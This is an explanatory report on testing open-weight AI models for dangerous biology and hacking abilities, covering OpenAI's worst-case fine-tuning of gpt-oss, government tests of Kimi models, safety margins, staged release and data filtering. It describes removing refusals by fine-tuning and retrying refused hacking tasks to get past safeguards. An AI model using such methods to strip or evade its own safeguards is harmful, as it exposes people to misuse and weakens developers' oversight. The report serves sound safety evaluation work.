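In the third step, called elicitation, testers may train away refusals, connect tools, improve the harness, allow more time and attempts, or fine-tune the model for the task. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained it further, the model scored above the human expert baseline.

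Testers also miss simpler methods. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, although it thought this was unlikely to have caused a serious underestimate of capabilities. Some safeguards barely hinder testers. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, AISI, the British government's testing institute, retried them a few times.

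Providers of the most powerful models can follow the EU's Code of Practice to comply with the AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches the abilities of likely misusers. For published weights, this should include fine-tuning, since anyone with the weights can do it.

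A company that hosts a model can retest it whenever someone finds a better method, and can still restrict or withdraw it, so each test only has to remain valid until the next one. A company can also retest weights it has published, but it can do little more than warn people. Its test before release therefore has to allow for everything people may do with the model for as long as they use it.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

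Before releasing the gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger one as dangerous as a capable attacker could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. Developers of other open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is a poor guide to how the model behaves after someone retrains it.

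Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and at least $1 million for computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch. Their first round of training cut the refusal rate to nearly zero without harming general ability. They then trained one version for biology and another for computer security, using OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods and giving the models tools such as a web browser.

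They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with those of open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level of ability that calls for stronger precautions. In biology, a model is at that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| | Biology | Computer security |
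|---|---|---|
| Effect of the fine-tuning | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight gains, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | Lower on three of four internal tests, about equal on outside tests | Lower on every test |
| Compared with other open-weight models | Usually the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |

The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively to use tools. None of the other methods Wallace and colleagues tried in computer security added more than four percentage points.

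OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might have missed some of gpt-oss's potential because their training sets were small, their harnesses were simple, and they did not use further pre-training to restore material that had been filtered out. They also did not fine-tune the rival models, so they may have overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

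METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine of them. OpenAI followed most of the advice on elicitation but ran only two of the six additional tests METR proposed. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them.

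OpenAI also limited the review to advice that researchers could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether publishing the weights was wise. The study's threat model left out cases such as METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the result for others to build on. Companies such as Cursor have since retrained open models on a very large scale.

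The worst-case model may have been close to the danger level. In biology, the fine-tuned model was roughly comparable to o3, which METR describes as close to OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI was already treating the newer ChatGPT Agent as High in that field. The study estimated what an attacker could do with the methods of mid-2025, with no stated allowance for better methods later.

Even so, OpenAI's testing was unusually thorough. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that Meta and DeepSeek had not visibly asked such questions before releasing their open models.

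### Government tests of open models in 2026

Much of the public evidence about the large open-weight models of 2026 comes from AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. They published their results at different points in each release:

| Model | Weights | Results published |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | AISI in July, after release |
| Kimi K3 | Planned by 27 July, after a hosted launch on 16 July | AISI and CAISI on 23 July, before the planned date |
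| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November, after a hosted launch in October | AISI on 8 December, after release |

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was ready four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for publishing the weights. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks that involved turning known browser flaws into attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the strongest models did so in about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the simulated attack or the browser tasks.

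UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model. They tested the model as supplied and, unlike OpenAI in its study, did not test a version fine-tuned for attacks. Their results therefore show the minimum that people could do with the weights.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level, and anyone could already download it when AISI published the finding.

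### Acting below the danger level

Davidson and colleagues recommended that testers use the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because people will find better enhancements later. They also proposed a safety buffer, in which a developer takes protective measures at a lower level of ability than the one it considers dangerous. If the buffer is large enough, the model stays below the dangerous level even after people improve it.

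A developer can create a buffer by setting its test to trigger a warning at a lower level of capability. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10 percent of attempts. The model reached the warning level if it passed half the tasks. A model that succeeded once in ten tries at five of ten tasks, and never at the other five, would trigger the warning with an average success rate of only 5 percent.

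Companies have found it hard to say how large the buffer should be. Anthropic's early policy also included a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale, meant to keep a model from crossing a danger level between tests. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish this buffer, and that current techniques could not confidently predict such a buffer. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because it thought rushed elicitation gave worse results.

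The first version also included a firmer commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, relies more on published arguments about risk. The company writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

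| Document | Margin | Repeat assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues, 2023 | Act below the danger level | Less margin needed if the developer monitors use |
| Anthropic's early policy | Low pass marks and a sixfold scaling buffer | Every 3 months, later every 6 |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | A reasoned case in each risk report | Every 3 to 6 months, and sooner for a significantly more capable public model |
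| Google DeepMind's framework, as reviewed in December 2025 | A "safety buffer" | More often if progress is fast |
| EU Code of Practice | An "appropriate" margin | At set trigger points during development and use |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's framework a score of 25 percent for explaining how it accounts for post-training enhancements. The framework lets the company test more often or lower its warning level "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". The reviewers wanted to know which enhancements the company had considered and how it had forecast their effects.

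The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks providers for a safety margin that accounts for improvements after the assessment and for tests that understated the model's abilities, but it lets them choose the size. A framework outline on METR's website, based partly on the Code, also calls for "appropriate safety margins". Providers may comply with the AI Act by means other than the Code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

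Retesting every six months works for a hosted model because the company can act on what it finds. A company can't recall published weights, so the safety margin it applies in testing before release has to allow for the later capability gains that retesting would otherwise catch.

### A worked margin

The simplest calculation adds the expected improvement to the current score:

projected score = current score + yearly gain × years

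Suppose a model scores 40 on a test, and experts judge that 60 would be dangerous. A hosted version only has to stay below 60 until its next test, in six months. If the developer publishes the weights, the model has to stay below 60 for as long as people use it, which may be three years.

| Assumed yearly gain | Hosted model after 6 months | Published model after 3 years | Decision on the weights |
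|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 41 | 46 | Publish |
| 5 points | 42.5 | 55 | Publish |
| 7 points | 43.5 | 61 | Withhold |
| 10 points | 45 | 70 | Withhold |

The decision on whether to publish the weights changes at a gain of 6.7 points a year. In every row, the developer could safely host the model and retest it. If the gain were 10 points a year, the developer could keep hosting a model that scored up to 55 but could publish only one that scored below 30.

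The evidence supports very different assumptions about how much a model will improve after release. Qwen2.5-32B improved by nearly 17 points on a difficult science test within five months of its release because other groups trained it to reason. Gpt-oss-120b had already received that kind of training, and OpenAI's fine-tuning barely improved its hacking scores. A single standard margin for later improvement would be too small for Qwen2.5-32B or needlessly large for gpt-oss-120b.

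Developers can reduce this uncertainty by applying the known enhancements before they set the margin. Suppose fine-tuning and better tools raise the example model's score from 40 to 52. The developer should start the calculation from 52 and allow only for methods that nobody has tried yet. At 2 points a year the model would reach 58 and publishing would be acceptable, but at 3 points a year it would reach 61, which is over the limit. A developer that started from 40 and used the same small gains would wrongly conclude that the model would stay well below the limit.

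The straight line is a simplification, since improvements often arrive in jumps and then level off. The margin also has to allow for error in the danger level, which experts usually set by judgement. If the true danger level is 55, the highest acceptable gain in the first example falls from 6.7 to 5 points a year.

### Cheaper attempts and the same score

Quantization and faster software should not add points to the projected score, because they do not raise peak capability. They affect the risk through the number of people who can use the model and the number of attempts each can afford. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

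1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance of success per attempt and k is the number of attempts. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 percent, someone who can afford ten attempts has a 65 percent chance of at least one success, and with 22 attempts the chance is 90 percent. One success in ten is weak evidence, though, and the true rate could be below 1 percent or above 40.

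Suppose 100 attackers can each afford one attempt at a task with a 10 percent success rate. They would succeed about 10 times. If running costs fall tenfold, each attacker can afford ten attempts. If ten times as many attackers can also afford the hardware, the expected number of successes rises to 1,000, even though the model's success rate per attempt has not changed.

A test that allows only a few attempts per problem can miss what people will do with a model once it becomes cheap to run. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 percent of a set of professional hacking puzzles. They thought this many attempts might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching open-source code in private, but would deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system. Testers can report success rates at several budgets, including some that assume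 future price cuts, so that the results remain useful if costs fall.

### Objections to a wide margin

A wide margin would prevent the release of some models that would never have become dangerous. AISI warns about the risks of open weights but also lists their benefits. Users can run a model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work and rely on a version that nobody can change or withdraw. Some safety research also requires the weights. A hosted service can provide some of these benefits, but not the same privacy or permanence. Developers can limit the loss by publishing a smaller model and hosting only the model that is too close to the danger level.

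Forecasts can also justify refusing any release. If scores rise 10 points a year, a model that scores zero today would reach 60 in six years. The calculation is useful only if the developer must support the assumed gain with measurements on similar models and state when the forecast ends. The three years in the example might be too long, because people usually move to better models sooner. A shorter period is reasonable only if someone also tests the newer models, because the danger would otherwise arrive with the next release.

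Many defenders of open models prefer to judge a release by its **marginal risk**, meaning how much it adds to what people can already do. Withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally capable one can already be downloaded. OpenAI gave the comparison with existing models more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, because it could not intervene after publishing the weights.

The argument is strong for a single release but can fail for a series. Suppose the best available open model scores 45 and the danger level is 60. If five developers in turn each publish a model 3 points better than the last, each can truthfully say that it added little, but the fifth model reaches 60. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend also considering absolute risk.

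A closed model with similar ability is a weak reason to publish weights, because the closed model's developer can still filter requests or withdraw the model. A fair comparison with another open model would give both the same fine-tuning and tools.

Anthropic uses marginal risk in a different decision, which is whether to keep developing models while competitors do the same. Its policy requires the company to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the board and an independent trust must explicitly approve the risk report. A developer of open models could adopt the same procedure before publishing weights.

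### The trial of 153 laboratory novices

High scores may also overestimate how much a model helps people in practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of this, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The companies' safety classifiers were switched off.

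Only 4 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of those without (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. The models often made mistakes on a task that required detailed designs, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognize such errors.

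The models may still have helped people in the trial. Those who had them did better on four of the five tasks, though not by a statistically significant amount. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people with the models than without them reached the step. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a modest disadvantage to more than twice the success rate.

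The trial was also too small to reliably detect a difference when so few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the other group to finish. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that the groups did not differ.

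Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. They tested novices who used models from mid-2025 and had only four hours of training in using them. Newer models, better tools or more experienced users could change the outcome. On the other hand, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, and the work would have been harder if they had also had to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project.

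The trial is a good reason not to treat an expert-level score on written questions as proof that novices can make a weapon. But it can't be used to calculate how much to lower the margin, because nobody knows how the gap between scores and practical help will change as models improve. The gap may be smaller in computer security, where the model can carry out the attack itself, but simulated networks still differ from real ones. The network that Kimi K3 attacked had no active defenders, and the attack triggered no response.

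### Staged release

A developer can host a model before publishing its weights. During that time, outsiders can test the model, and the developer can watch how people misuse it and still withdraw it. Sending the weights to selected researchers is riskier. Meta did this with LLaMA, and the weights leaked within a week.

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model 11 days before the deadline for releasing its weights. That was enough time for a preliminary government assessment but probably too short for a study like OpenAI's. METR's recommendations alone could take up to 14 business days to carry out. The company began hosting Kimi K3.1 Pro the month before it released the weights, but AISI published its results only after the release.

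Delay also gives defenders time to use the hosted model to find and fix weaknesses. Testing during the delay could influence the release decision only if the developer gave testers adequate access and agreed in advance on results that would stop the release. A fixed publication date, as with Kimi K3, makes that harder.

### Filtering the training data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, where fine-tuning can bring it out again. Developers can instead remove some of that knowledge from the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer.

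Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the six-operations formula, roughly as much as Muennighoff and colleagues used to teach a model to reason. The attacker in OpenAI's study had far more compute. At $2 per chip-hour and half of peak speed, $1 million buys about 9 × 10^23 FLOP on H100 chips, about 70,000 times as much as the fine-tuning took. The filtering experiment therefore shows that filtering can withstand tampering that uses little compute, but it doesn't show what a well-funded attacker with good data could do.

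Partially filtering training data may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology data sets when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that reduction. They saw a possible benefit in this, since an attacker might not gain much quickly by adding the missing text back.

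Filtering has other limits. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when a person or a search tool put it in the prompt. Filtering also suits biology better than computer security, where the knowledge an attacker needs overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. And because filtering happens before training, a developer that discovers the danger in a test just before release would have to train the model again.

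### Monitoring after release

Davidson and colleagues noted that developers of hosted models could use a smaller buffer if they monitored how customers used a model and blocked risky enhancements. A developer cannot see what people do with downloaded weights on their own machines, so this reason for a smaller buffer does not apply to open models.

After publishing the weights, a developer can still search model-sharing sites for altered versions, collect reports of misuse, and repeat its tests when someone publishes a better fine-tuning method or harness. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer can warn the people who might be attacked and ask sites to remove the worst versions, but copies will remain elsewhere, as happened with Stable Diffusion.

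Repeated tests would also provide the data that developers now lack for setting margins. If developers retested the same weights every six months with the best public enhancements, they could calculate how many points a published model usually gains per year and in which fields. They could use that figure to decide whether to publish the next model.
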